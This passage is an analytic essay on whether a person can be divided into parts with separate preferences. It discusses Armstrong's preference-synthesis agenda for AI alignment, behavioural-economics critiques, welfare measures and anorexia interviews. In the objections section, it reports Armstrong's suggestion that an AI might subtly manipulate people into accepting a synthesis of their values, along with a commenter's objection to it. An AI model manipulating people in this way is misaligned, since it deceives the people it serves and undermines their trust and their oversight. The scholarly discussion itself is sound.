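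The prompts are short because questions can create the preferences they are meant to reveal. *Resolving human values* gives the example of someone who has never thought about liposuction. They may turn against it if the description begins by saying that lazy people can cheat this way, but favour it if it begins by saying that efficient people can optimise this way. In that earlier version, Armstrong averaged over futures in which the person forms a view without undue influence. One-step hypotheticals stay closer to the person as they are, but he still expects differently worded questions to get contradictory answers. He treats the pattern of contradictions as information about the person.

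*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong 2019) discusses a person whose attitude to a violin would change after one or two questions, which would taint any later answers. A commenter reasonably asks whether the first answers might be the tainted ones, since people usually understand a subject better after thinking about it longer. Railton would trust Ana's views on smoking more after she had thought about it with all the facts, while Armstrong trusts them more before anyone has prompted her to think about it. Both positions are normative assumptions, and we can't use Ana's answers to choose between them.

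Armstrong also distinguishes simple answers from composite ones. He imagines that during the Notre-Dame fire, ten firefighters could go in to save a relic, with a 10% chance that all of them die. Someone might give the simple answer, an immediate feeling that no object is worth a life. Armstrong's own answer is composite. He values old things, suspects himself of status quo bias, converts the risk into one expected death, considers that firefighters accept danger, and decides against sending them in. He counts this as many partial preferences connected by reasoning, so the final answer isn't itself a partial preference.

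Each partial preference has a weight for how strongly the person holds it. The procedure reduces the weight of preferences about very unfamiliar situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, even when the person feels certain about them. This is another assumption the designer makes, not the person.

An observer also has to know what a mental model is about. Armstrong proposes testing this by prediction. If a pattern of brain activity is supposed to mean hunger but predicts that the person will have sex rather than eat, that interpretation is wrong. This test should work for rabbits, cinemas and hunger. It seems to work less well for the label "better", because that label could predict only what the person goes on to say and do, and an account that reverses the person's preferences fits those too. The observer still needs something like the assumption about regret to tell whether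 "better" marks what the person prefers or the opposite.

### Adding the pieces together

The next step is to group similar partial preferences and generalise each group until it applies to every situation. A fear of the mugger in the alley might become a dislike of pain, violence and theft anywhere. Armstrong expects ordinary machine learning clustering methods to do much of this. For concepts that break down in unfamiliar situations, he suggests using their connotations. Someone who wants "natural" products probably wants healthy, traditional and non-polluting ones, and those ideas are easier to apply in strange futures than "natural" is.

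The groups will often conflict, and the default is to add them up according to their weights. Armstrong thinks compromises will then appear by themselves, because people's preferences are rarely exact opposites. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play violent games online.

One has to put the preferences on a common scale before adding them up. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0, and that he hadn't found any method with all the formal properties one would like. One difficulty with his method is that adding an option the person would never choose can change how much a preference counts. Suppose that, judged only by Ana's liking for company, three possible evenings rate 0, 2 and 10. The average is 4, so the second-best evening scores −0.33 and the best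 scores 1, a gap of 1.33. Adding a fourth evening that she would never choose, also rated 0, lowers the average to 3 and the gap to 1.14. Her liking for company then counts for less against her other preferences, although it hasn't changed.

Some preferences are about the world and others about the kind of person one is. Armstrong wants some human being to understand black holes, and he separately wants to understand them himself. He thinks preferences about identity are more fragile, so by default he combines them with a smooth minimum, which stops any of them from falling very low. A common version for two scores is

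smoothmin(x, y) = −ln(e^−x + e^−y).

Suppose Ana wants to be someone who keeps her promises and someone who is easy company. One way of living scores 9 on the first wish and 1 on the second, and another scores 4 on both. Adding the scores favours the first way of living, by 10 to 8, while taking their smooth minimum favours the second, by about 3.3 to 1.0. If Ana also wants to be a non-smoker, the result could therefore depend on whether that wish is classed as a preference about the world (fewer health problems) or about herself.

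Armstrong aims for a utility function, even though he thinks people are nothing like one, because he wants stability. Someone who would swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for mousse will probably notice the cycle and stop, but where they stop depends on the order of the offers. He would rather resolve such conflicts deliberately than leave them to accidents like this.

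### Preferences about preferences

Meta-preferences are preferences about which preferences to have or how much they should count. They play much the same role as reflective endorsement does in Frankfurt's account, except that they work by raising or lowering the weights of the preferences below them. A weak meta-preference need not override a strong preference. For example, a vague wish to meet some formal standard of behaviour can leave the weight of a strong love for a particular person almost unchanged.

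*Resolving human values* distinguishes between wanting to be thin, wanting to be fat and wanting not to care about one's weight, which are easy to confuse. The last makes the preference for being thin count for less, but never for less than zero, because it isn't a wish to be fat. Similarly, if Ana disowns her craving completely, the procedure ignores the craving rather than concluding that she wants to suffer from withdrawal.

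Meta-preferences can also conflict with each other. The same post deals with this by putting a person's values in some order, adjusting the weight of each by the endorsements of those before it, and averaging over all possible orders. Suppose Ana's Sunday resolve has a weight of 1 and rejects her resentment of it, while the resentment has a weight of 0.6 and rejects the resolve. If the resolve comes first, it keeps its full weight and the resentment drops to zero. If the resentment comes first, it keeps 0.6 and the resolve drops to 0.4. On average, the resolve gets 0.7 and the resentment 0.3, whichever one Ana consults first. Armstrong says there is no real insight in this mathematics, and it does settle the conflict by stipulation, but it gives a single answer where asking Ana at different times gave conflicting ones.

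The 2019 agenda is more cautious. It sorts meta-preferences into levels, and each level can refer only to those below it. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the procedure as working from the top level down and updating itself after each level.

Some meta-preferences concern the synthesis itself. A philosopher may want simple principles to count for more, and Armstrong allows this. He doesn't allow the demand that the final utility function be simple, because that would constrain the result directly instead of changing how the parts contribute to it. By default, the procedure doesn't favour long-term wishes over short-term ones, so wanting to be thin doesn't automatically outweigh wanting a slice of cake. But most people have a meta-preference for long-term wishes, which would give those wishes more weight.

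Finally, someone checks the result for disasters. Including everything the person cares about gives some protection. If a bad generalisation from preferences about pain and autonomy implied killing everyone, a strong preference against killing everyone would count against that conclusion. Armstrong finds any further check puzzling, because the synthesis is supposed to define what the person wants, and it isn't clear what other standard it could fail. He answers that some of our worries, such as the fear of a hellish world that nobody could describe to us, don't fit the format of partial preferences and have to stay outside the procedure.

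The synthesis corrects mistakes of fact but isn't meant to produce an ideal person. If someone wants to date a particular person because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the procedure keeps the wish for happiness and respect and drops the wish for the date. A bigot's utility function will still be bigoted. Armstrong distrusts repeated idealisation because steps that each look reasonable can add up to an enormous change in values. He imagines a version of himself who keeps wanting to be more compassionate, comes to value insects as much as people, then rocks as much as people, and finally gets rid of people to protect the rocks.

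### The robot that turned on the radio

Armstrong discussed subagents most directly in two posts about hierarchical systems, which grew out of a conversation with the AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In one example, a robot has to put block A into storage, but block B is in the way. The top level of its program passes the problem to a subroutine whose task is to grip B. For some reason, the subroutine turns on the radio before gripping B.

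In one possible program, this is a mistake. The subroutine's only goal is to have B in its grip, and its list of plans includes the false claim that turning on the radio will achieve this. When the radio doesn't move B, the subroutine grips B in the usual way. In another program that plays the same music, the subroutine has two goals, gripping B and enjoyment, and its list includes turning on the radio as a way to achieve enjoyment. Armstrong describes this subroutine as a subagent whose preferences aren't aligned with the rest of the robot. As with Alice's poker programs, he cautions that naming a variable "Enjoyment" doesn't make it enjoyment.

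Even if the label is accurate, the whole robot's goal could be to store A, to play music, or some mixture. The same structure could describe an employee who follows a manager's instructions but likes to have the radio on, or a part of a brain that the rest of the brain doesn't endorse. Armstrong thinks the robot's true goal is underspecified until one looks for meta-preferences. If another module reviews the program and keeps recommending the deletion of the enjoyment goal, then storing A is the main goal and the enjoyment goal is closer to noise. But if a company has a legal department that protects decent working conditions even when they cost the shareholders money, then its employees' comfort is one of the company's goals. Without any meta-preferences, he concludes, many ways of assigning goals to the system are "equally valid".

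Ana has plenty of meta-preferences, so her case should be easier. But Armstrong adds that he might still value a subagent that the rest of the system has overruled. For example, if a slave state clearly wants to invade its neighbours, at every level of its organisation, he still cares what the slaves want. A defender of Ana's craver could make the same argument, though it is much less persuasive for a craving than for a slave.

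In the second post, Armstrong assumes that no piece of the robot deserves ethical consideration, and asks whether an observer can work out the whole robot's goal even if some pieces are bad at their jobs. He first identifies each piece's job, then estimates the overall goal from those jobs. He takes a subroutine's job to be the goal of the part of the program that calls it. The robot's plan is now to turn on the radio and grip B, which works, although gripping B doesn't require the radio to be on. If a higher level judges the plan by its number of steps, the subroutine is doing its job badly, but if a higher level has the goal of turning on the radio, it is doing its job well. The subroutine's code is identical in both cases, so an observer who examined only that code couldn't tell how well it was doing its job.

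The assumption at the start of the second post matters a good deal. If Ana's craver is just a piece with a job, such as calming her down, one can call it inefficient and replace it with a breathing exercise, but if it is a subagent, replacing it overrides somebody's wishes. Armstrong assumes an answer to whether a piece is a subagent before he applies his method for finding its job.

### The fear of flying

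The agenda mentions people who are afraid of flying and don't want to be. Suppose one such person, Leo, is deciding whether to fly to see his family. His fear counts 5 against going, the discomfort of the journey counts 3 against, and seeing his family counts 5 in favour. Suppose he also has a meta-preference strong enough to halve the weight of whatever it applies to.

| What the meta-preference halves | Against flying | For flying | Leo should |
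|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 | stay at home |
| fear | 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 | 5 | stay at home |
| fear and discomfort, grouped as one part | (5 + 3) / 2 = 4 | 5 | fly |

The last two rows use the same feelings, weights and meta-preference. They differ only in whether Leo has one part that hates flying or two parts that object to it for different reasons. Meta-preferences were supposed to help choose between decompositions, but using them here still requires choosing how to group Leo's feelings into parts.

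The grouping matters only for some strengths of meta-preference. Let k be the fraction of its weight that a targeted part keeps. If the meta-preference targets only the fear, Leo should fly when 5k + 3 < 5, so when k is below 0.4. If the two parts are grouped, he should fly when 8k < 5, so when k is below 0.625. The grouping therefore decides whether he should fly when k is between 0.4 and 0.625, which includes a meta-preference that halves the weight of what it targets (k = 0.5).

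Armstrong would also let meta-preferences guide the grouping. A wish to be free of bias contains some idea of what a bias is, and the procedure could use that idea to sort the preferences. If Leo says he doesn't want irrational fears to run his life, his fear of flying probably belongs with his fear of lifts and not with his dislike of cramped knees. But if he says he wishes he didn't hate flying, he seems to mean both the fear and the discomfort. He may never have considered the difference, and asking him about it could create his view. People can also endorse a fear in part. Armstrong points out that nobody wants a fairground ride to paralyse them with fear or to feel perfectly safe and bland.

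Grouping affects the totals even without meta-preferences. Suppose Leo says, in answer to separate questions, that he is afraid of take-off, turbulence and flying over water. These could be three fears, each with its own weight, or three measurements of one fear. Counting them separately would let an observer increase the weight of any feeling just by asking more questions about it. Merging them avoids this but could erase a real difference, for example if Leo would happily fly over land.

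Sometimes a compromise removes the problem, as Armstrong expects. If Leo could take a night train with a discomfort of 2 and no fear, it would score 5 − 2 = 3. Flying scores at most 1 in the table and staying at home scores 0, so the train scores highest however one groups his feelings. If his family lives on another continent, he can't take a train.

### Objections and replies

Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on Armstrong's work, doubted that anyone could carry out the step that turns partial preferences into general ones. He has preferences that favour positive conscious experiences, but he doesn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Clustering algorithms won't solve this. People extend such ideas by doing philosophy, a process nobody understands very well. Armstrong agreed that current machine learning couldn't do this, but said the difficulty belonged to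 the earlier step of working out what mental symbols refer to. The problem is just as hard at that step, because the connotations of "conscious" come from dealing with people and animals and may not apply to a strange machine.

Wei Dai also asked what would happen to someone who wants to discover his values through philosophy, such as the moral philosopher William MacAskill. Extracting MacAskill's meta-preferences correctly seems to require learning from him how to do philosophy. Armstrong replied that the procedure would probably produce something MacAskill could see the reasons for, but that he would say didn't fit together as he would like. This is what Armstrong means by an adequate synthesis, as opposed to an elegant one. It is a reasonable aim if the alternative is no synthesis, but MacAskill might feel that his strongest meta-preference had been outweighed.

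Another exchange seems more damaging. Wei Dai thought that many people have terrible meta-preferences, and worried about a method that relied on them. Armstrong answered that in those cases he would give preferences more weight and meta-preferences less. That would suit Huckleberry Finn, whose sympathy for Jim is better than his considered principles. But someone has to recognise which meta-preferences are terrible, and the person who holds them won't. Armstrong distinguishes the designers' meta-preferences from the subject's, and accepts that designers may have to override the subject's, since few people have thought about how to synthesise their preferences.

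Self-referential meta-preferences also cause problems. The wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so a rule that rewards simplicity would keep strengthening it. The wish to penalise all simple meta-preferences is also simple, so it would penalise itself. Ordering the levels prevents most loops, but only by excluding self-referential preferences, which Armstrong lists among the unsolved problems.

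The version that worries him most in practice is ordinary contrariness. He expects almost everybody to reject a synthesis of their preferences just because someone else worked it out for them. He compares this to a Gödel sentence, a mathematical statement that refers to its own unprovability, because the person in effect prefers any synthesis except the one they get. He suggests that if they would object equally to every synthesis, one may as well ignore the objection. He also suggests involving the person in the construction, which sounds sensible, and that an AI might subtly manipulate them into accepting a result known to be safe. A commenter objected that people who discovered the manipulation would rebel more and trust the AI less. Such manipulation would also closely resemble the case of the hypnotist who makes Ana approve of her craving.

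Some critics doubt the format. A commenter on *One-step hypothetical preferences* doubts that the mind contains separate preferences, and points out that a person may prefer an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow. Armstrong treats the reversal as a preference that depends on circumstances, such as what the person ate yesterday. This works, but enough such conditions could accommodate any behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges utility functions more generally, because they neglect the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. On that view, giving Leo's fear and his love for his family a 5 each may already be a mistake.

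Armstrong generally answers worries about arbitrary choices by arguing that most of them shouldn't matter much. There are many ways to scale, group and combine preferences, and he hopes they all lead to acceptable outcomes. He gives the example of someone torn between two moral theories, one based on total happiness and the other on average happiness. A powerful AI that weighted them 45 to 55 might build a very different world from one that weighted them equally. But if the person thinks only that the two theories are about equally important, they shouldn't see one world as a disaster unless they see the other as one too.

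This is plausible for Leo, since neither a missed visit nor an unpleasant flight would do him serious harm. It is less reassuring when the weights are close and the options are to help someone stop smoking or to hand them a cigarette. It also limits the program's use as a criterion for choosing a decomposition, because Armstrong's standard accepts every adequate grouping of Leo's feelings, even if he would fly under one and stay home under another.

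### Concepts that come apart

Armstrong gave his agenda a little over a 10% chance of leading to safe AI by itself, and a 95% chance of containing ideas that would help other approaches. By 2022 he had left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for a company called Aligned AI and was concentrating on the problem Wei Dai had raised of how to extend a preference to situations it wasn't formed in. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview from that year, he calls this problem model splintering, which happens when the concepts that define a goal no longer fit the world. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the goal to situations where this has happened.

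A concept can have one clear successor, as energy more or less did when relativity replaced Newton's physics, or it can have several. The old idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel. Armstrong thinks values often split like this, and he doesn't believe there is a true essence of human value that would make one successor correct.

One set of simple images in his company's experiments showed smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". A system that learns to tell these apart could be using the faces or the words, and nothing in the training images shows which it should use. When it later meets a smiling face with "sad" written on it, it should produce both readings as candidates. Armstrong considers generating a good candidate harder than choosing among the candidates afterwards, and he sees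 having a person choose as only a stopgap.

Armstrong still relied on meta-preferences to help with the choice. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked what would rule out a strange extrapolation, such as wanting more money in the bank until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and less money after that. Armstrong first suggested that such oddities would cancel out, since a sudden reversal is no more likely than a sudden doubling. Filan replied that averaging a value with its opposite gives zero, so the person would not care about anything. Armstrong then appealed to the complexity of the reversal, to the absence of similar reversals elsewhere in human values, and to what people would say if asked whether they wanted their values to flip. He acknowledged that their answer counts as evidence only if one makes assumptions about how statements relate to values, so his program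 still depended on the normative assumption it started from.

Another of the experiments bears directly on how to divide a person. Each image showed two digits, one above the other, and they were always both zeros or both ones. People see two features in these images, the upper digit and the lower digit. A learning system could use hundreds, because any curve of either digit is enough to tell the two kinds of image apart. Armstrong reports that the useful division depends on which images the system is given next. It should separate the top from the bottom if the new images show a zero above a one, or the left halves of the digits from the right halves if those don't match.

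The same could be true of Leo. If he has only ever flown in a cramped seat, his fear and discomfort have always come together, and a single part that hates flying can explain everything he has felt on a plane. If he then had one frightening flight in a comfortable seat, an observer would have a reason to count two parts. But the observer would have to decide whether that reason applies if Leo never takes that flight.

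## The view that no division is privileged

If Leo never flies in a comfortable seat, he will never feel his fear of flying separately from his discomfort. There may then be no right answer about whether he has one part that hates flying or two, and the same may be true of everyone else.

The best argument for this view starts with an observer who knows Ana's whole policy, every process in her brain, where her motives came from and everything she would say about them. If several divisions still fit, it is hard to see what could make one of them right. Charlie Steiner, who writes about how machines could learn human values, argues along these lines in *Goodhart*. If the exact state of a person's brain is consistent with different conclusions about what they want, their feeling of having one true set of values is a poor basis for finding out what they want.

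Steiner thinks that an account of what someone values needs the support of impersonal facts, so a division that predicts that Ana will smoke in front of her niece is wrong. But several accounts can have that support, and we needn't assume that only one of them is true. A doctor who doesn't know which of two viruses Ana has should weigh the possibilities by their probability, because only one virus is making her ill. The planner-and-craver account and the three-drives account could both be right, like a street map and a railway map of the same city.

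### Different divisions for different purposes

The best division of Ana could depend on its use, just as the best map depends on how someone is travelling. A neuroscientist testing a drug for cravings needs a division that follows brain mechanisms, and may have no use for separating a planner from a craver if both rely on one valuation system. A therapist needs parts that Ana can recognise and talk about, even if no brain circuit corresponds to them. Someone advising her about jobs needs to know how much of her smoking comes from wanting calm and company, since a different job could change that.

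Prediction is only one of these purposes, and it may be a bad guide to what people want. Steiner argues in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* that human values appear only at levels of description more abstract than biology but less abstract than population statistics. If we judge models only by their predictions, we will tend to prefer more and more detailed ones, and a detailed enough model of Ana would describe her cells, which don't want anything.

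The level of description matters most when circumstances change. Someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants their organs to stay as they are would make much the same choices today. If good artificial organs became available, only the first might want them. A commenter objected that people learn the values of foreigners fairly well, even though everyone's brain encodes the world differently. Steiner replied that the simplest way to learn those values is to learn which concepts the foreigners use. He added that watching a little of their behaviour without being able to talk to them would work much worse.

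Making the division depend on a purpose can just move the problem into the choice of purpose. The neuroscientist can run experiments to find which division best predicts the drug's effects, but the purpose of helping Ana gives her friend much less guidance. If it means helping her to stop smoking, the friend has already sided with the part of her that wants to quit. If it means helping her to get what she wants, the friend has to divide her into subagents first to know what that is.

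Purposes can also conflict. At the wedding, a therapist might recommend listening to the part of Ana that wants a cigarette, while a doctor might recommend keeping the packet hidden. A defender of purpose-relativity can say that they disagree about what to do for Ana, not about how many parts she has, and that it is better to have that argument openly. That seems right, but it is little help to a friend who hoped a division would show what to do.

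On Steiner's view, Ana should have a say in how others model her. They should choose a model by learning how she wants to be modeled, not by applying principles that ignore what she wants. This brings back endorsement, but only as a claim about how others should treat Ana, regardless of what is going on in her brain. Even so, one division has a special status whenever anyone acts on her behalf, and the earlier worries about hypnotists and Sunday evenings apply again.

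Learning how Ana wants others to model her is also circular, because an observer must already have a model in which she wants things. Steiner accepts this circularity. Perhaps an observer could start with a rough model, use it to infer how Ana wants to be modelled, revise it, and repeat until the model stopped changing.

But the process could stop in more than one place. An observer who starts with a planner and a craver may treat what Ana says on Sundays, when she talks about a struggle, as her considered view. An observer who starts with three drives may give more weight to what she says on the balcony, where she talks about her colleagues. Each model would then have Ana's approval, as that model interprets it. In comments on the agenda, Steiner also warns that people often say things about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous to carry out. So an observer can't simply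 do what Ana says about how to model her, and has to judge which of her remarks to trust.

### No inner agent to find

Some economists doubt that a person contains anything for a division to describe. Behavioural economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, then try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that it uses the shell to explain the mistakes without explaining how the agent thinks.

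In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had just received a mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. Already having the mug hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as much. But this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and there may be no inner agent who knows which.

Infante and colleagues' main argument concerns Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner with the same feelings as Joe but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be. If those facts don't determine which matters more, he can follow his inclination towards whatever is at the front without making any error of reasoning. He could adopt a fixed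 ranking for the sake of consistency, but he would be inventing it rather than discovering one that Joe already had.

One reply is that the inner agent is slow, conscious thinking, which automatic reactions sometimes overrule. Infante and colleagues answer that conscious thinking evolved later than the automatic processes and seems mainly to assist them when they run into difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect it to have its own complete set of preferences.

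A defender could also give up the idea of an inner agent and say that Joe's corrected preferences are those he would have if his attitudes were consistent. The original critique targeted the philosopher Daniel Hausman, among others, but in *On the Econ within* (2016) Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. Consistency alone doesn't require an inner agent, but there are usually several ways to become consistent. The students could consistently value the mug at $3.12, $7.12 or $5, as long as they gave the same value however the question came up.

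This critique is much stronger against dividing Joe than against dividing Ana. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. They also say that a two-system model may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails, which is close to a description of Ana. Their argument shows that inconsistent choices alone don't establish an inner agent, but it doesn't rule out establishing one with other evidence.

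The economist Bernheim suggests that people may have many separate feelings without any overall sense of how well their lives are going. He might, for example, be worried about money, pleased about his work and irritated by a mosquito bite. He thinks people combine such feelings only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weight each feeling gets can depend on what is on their mind at the time. He is sceptical of the idea of multiple selves, which he compares to a mild form of multiple personality disorder.

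If Bernheim is right, Ana contains no permanent planner or craver, and she decides afresh after each phone call. But she still needs something to weigh, such as relief, company and health, and this looks a lot like the account with three drives. Bernheim could call these considerations rather than agents, but anyone modelling Ana would still have to choose a list of them, and several lists might fit.

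Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also hold, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, that people construct their preferences from their values and their reasons for acting. They conclude that an AI assistant should meet the standards appropriate to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them, rather than aim to satisfy its user's preferences. Ana's friend could similarly ask what a good friend would do. Someone who has promised to keep a packet hidden all evening should probably keep it hidden, and the friend can see this without deciding how many parts anyone has.

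This works well where people agree on the standard. But a rule that earlier requests override later ones favours whichever part of Ana makes plans, so people who disagree about her parts can also disagree about the rule. Her friend could agree on the rule with her beforehand, but they would probably do that on a calm evening when she doesn't want a cigarette, which would favour the same part.

Infante and colleagues don't object to making someone's preferences consistent, which they call regularisation, as long as nobody claims to be uncovering the person's true preferences. An economist mapping unemployment might give every job seeker one home address, although some have two homes and others have none. Nobody would think this showed where they really live. Similarly, a doctor might make an unconscious patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey fit a standard model of choice. Dividing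 a person into a planner and a craver could be useful in the same way. However, there may be several ways to make the answers consistent, and the doctor's choice among them has consequences for the patient.

### Acting only where the divisions agree

A more cautious approach is to keep every division that fits and act only on what those divisions have in common. In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, Green and Hojman explain inconsistent choices as compromises between conflicting preferences that a person holds at the same time. More than one set of preferences can usually explain the same choices, so Green and Hojman keep all such sets and calculate bounds on how much a change helps or harms the person.

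Bernheim and Rangel apply a similar idea directly to choices. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any situation that counts. A situation consists of the available options and the conditions in which someone chooses among them, such as the time of day or the order in which the options appear. If Ana sometimes smokes when she could have gone for a walk, and sometimes walks when she could have smoked, neither option is unambiguously chosen over the other.

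This relation cannot contain a cycle. Suppose Ana unambiguously chose a walk over nicotine gum, gum over a cigarette, and a cigarette over a walk. Then she would never take gum when a walk was available, a cigarette when gum was available, or a walk when a cigarette was available. If someone offered her all three, she couldn't take any of them. But she would take something, so the cycle is impossible. The relation also never overrules a choice, since it never ranks one option above another that Ana chose when both were available. No other relation with this property ranks more pairs of options, because any extra ranking would put some x above some y that Ana had chosen when x was available.

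Bernheim and Rangel also prove that if each condition brings out a self with its own utility function, and every self could face every menu, then x is unambiguously chosen over y exactly when every self prefers x to y. One can apply the same test to whole divisions. Suppose each division of Ana implies a ranking of four ways to spend her break by how good each would be for her. The rankings below are invented.

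| Division added | Its ranking, best first | Pairs on which all the divisions so far agree |
|---|---|---|
| one agent, with her poor foresight corrected | walk, gum, desk, cigarette | 6 out of 6 |
| planner and craver | gum, walk, desk, cigarette | 5 |
| three drives | walk, cigarette, gum, desk | 3 |
| one agent who wants to be ill and always fails | cigarette, desk, gum, walk | 0 |

Adding a division can remove agreement between the rankings but can't create it. Under each of the first three divisions, a walk ranks above both a cigarette and staying at her desk, and gum ranks above staying at her desk. But those three already differ on whether gum ranks above a cigarette, which is probably the comparison that matters most to someone trying to quit. The last division reverses the first one's ranking, so no comparison comes out the same under every division.

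The reversed division fits Ana's behaviour as well as the original does. Her friend can exclude it only with a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong recommends, so this approach still needs a criterion for which divisions to admit. Bernheim and Rangel report that Green and Hojman's method generally departs from standard welfare analysis even when someone's choices are perfectly consistent. This is presumably because consistent choices can also look like a compromise between conflicting preferences.

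Bernheim and Rangel's own relation can also fail to rank options because it gets weaker as benefits get further away. In the model where β reduces the value of every delayed reward, suppose β is 0.95, δ is very close to 1 and each period lasts a day. Ana would give up a pleasure today for a later benefit about 5% larger. But if every way of arranging the decision counts, the later benefit is unambiguously better only if it is more than 1/0.95ⁿ times as large, where n is the delay in days. That is about 4.7 times as large after 30 days and about 100 times after 90. The threshold rises because the decision could be arranged in daily steps, with a temptation at each one. If Ana expects to give in to a smaller temptation tomorrow, she gains very little by waiting, so she may as well give in today. The harm from smoking is mostly decades away, so the relation would almost never rank her health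 above smoking.

Bernheim and Rangel's remedy is to exclude choices made in some situations, such as when people misunderstand their options. Some American visitors to Britain, for example, look only to the left before stepping into the road. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that things associated with a drug can disrupt the brain's system for forecasting rewards, so choices made in their presence shouldn't count. By that argument, Ana's choices to smoke on the balcony would be excluded, while her decisions to commit herself in advance would still count. This may be reasonable, but it effectively favors the planner.

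Asking Ana which of her choices should count doesn't avoid this. Bernheim and Rangel point out that she would have to answer before the temptation arrived, and it isn't clear why a judgement made in advance should decide whether judgements made in advance are better than those made in the moment. Her answer would also be one more choice, and adding it without discarding any others could reduce the number of pairs the relation ranks but not increase it.

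### When the divisions disagree

Bernheim accepts the remaining ambiguity. If someone values an object at anywhere from $3 to $5, depending on how the question is asked, Bernheim concludes that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them. They should buy it for $2 and refuse to pay $6. At $4 his approach gives no verdict, but the person still has to either buy it or not.

Ana's friend is in that position at the wedding. If the divisions disagree about whether to hand back the packet, and the friend therefore does nothing, Ana doesn't get a cigarette, which is what she wanted earlier in the day. If Ana had kept the packet in her own bag, the friend's doing nothing would have let her smoke. A rule of acting only when the divisions agree therefore favours whoever arranged the starting point. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, whom Infante and colleagues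 criticise, make a similar point about the cafeteria, where the director has to put something at the front of the counter.

A defender can reply that partial agreement is often enough. The friend could suggest a walk, which is better than a cigarette on all three of the sensible divisions in the table. Steiner similarly recommends caution about moving into situations where different models of a person's preferences disagree. Steiner thinks the whole idea of human preferences breaks down in those situations, and doesn't believe they contain some indescribably good world.

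A commenter agreed that situations picked to produce strange verdicts are especially bad, but objected that sometimes every option is new. Suppose a new drug could permanently remove Ana's craving for nicotine. If she is one agent with poor foresight, the drug would save her from a mistake she makes every day. If she is a planner and a craver, it would remove a part of her that has its own aims. If she has three drives, it would remove one of her ways of finding calm and company without replacing it. If she turned the drug down because the three accounts disagree, she would keep smoking ten cigarettes a day.

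## The same people judged by each criterion

None of Ana's three conflicting accounts does best under every criterion. Each comes out ahead under at least one, and most of the verdicts depend on facts about Ana that nobody has collected.

### Ana

| Criterion | Account it favours | Facts that could change the verdict | Advice to someone helping her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest description | planner and craver, narrowly | what she does on breaks away from the balcony | expect trouble after tense calls and plan for it |
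| Separate mechanisms | one agent, or three drives | whether stimulating some brain area changes her craving and nothing else | change what she has in mind when she chooses |
| Stability | planner and craver, if only ordinary changes count | whether she lights up as often without nicotine | offer the craver relief from another source, such as patches |
| Evolutionary function | three drives, roughly | whether calm and company each evolved to do a separate job | find her calm and company elsewhere |
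| Endorsement | none in particular, but it sides with stopping | what she says while smoking, as well as on Sundays | keep the packet hidden |
| Armstrong's synthesis | none until someone groups her preferences | how strongly she holds each preference and meta-preference | do whatever scores best overall |

A craver with two triggers, tense calls and the balcony, is probably the shortest account of when Ana smokes, because three drives with shifting weights take more bits to describe. But new data could easily reverse this. Suppose her employer closes the balcony, and over the next 40 breaks in the no-smoking café she slips out for a cigarette only twice. Recording what she did would take about 127 bits under the craver model if it gave her a 90% chance of smoking in each break, but only about 11 bits under the three-drive model if it gave her a 5% chance.

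Ana's friend could also easily test for poor foresight by asking her on Sunday evening to bet a small sum on whether she'll have bought cigarettes by Monday noon. If she is one agent who never sees the craving coming, she'll bet that she won't buy any and lose, but if she contains a planner who throws the packet away because it knows about the craver, she'll bet that she will. The bet is less useful for testing whether she has three drives, since someone with three drives could be good or bad at predicting herself.

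Endorsement is the only one of the six criteria that directly settles what the friend should do with the packet at the wedding. The three accounts overlap more in their advice on other matters. For example, fewer tense calls would help on all three, whether the calls tempt a short-sighted agent, wake a craver or leave her badly in need of calm.

### Anorexia as another self or as oneself

People with anorexia nervosa restrict what they eat, sometimes until they are in danger of dying. Tony Hope, Jacinta Tan and two colleagues interviewed 29 young women in southern England who had the illness or had recently had it. Almost all the women brought up a real or authentic self without being asked about it, according to The Hastings Center's *Study of Women with Anorexia Nervosa Finds Inner Conflicts* (2011). One said, "It feels like there's two of you inside", and described a constant battle between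 her anorexia and the real her.

Others don't feel this separation. In *Externalizing your eating disorder*, Voswinkel, Rijkers and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 Dutch patients aged 17 to 34. One felt that the illness was "something from the outside", while another said it felt "as if we have fused together". The differences had no apparent link to weight or time since diagnosis, though 14 people are too few to rule one out. In *It Was Something Outside of Me, Controlling Me*, Skolnick, Gledhill and Satherley (2026) found the same range among ten people aged 15 to 21 who had finished treatment. They called the illness a "demon" or a "parasite", but one, Rosie, said at one time "it was all of me". Many moved back and forth between the two views.

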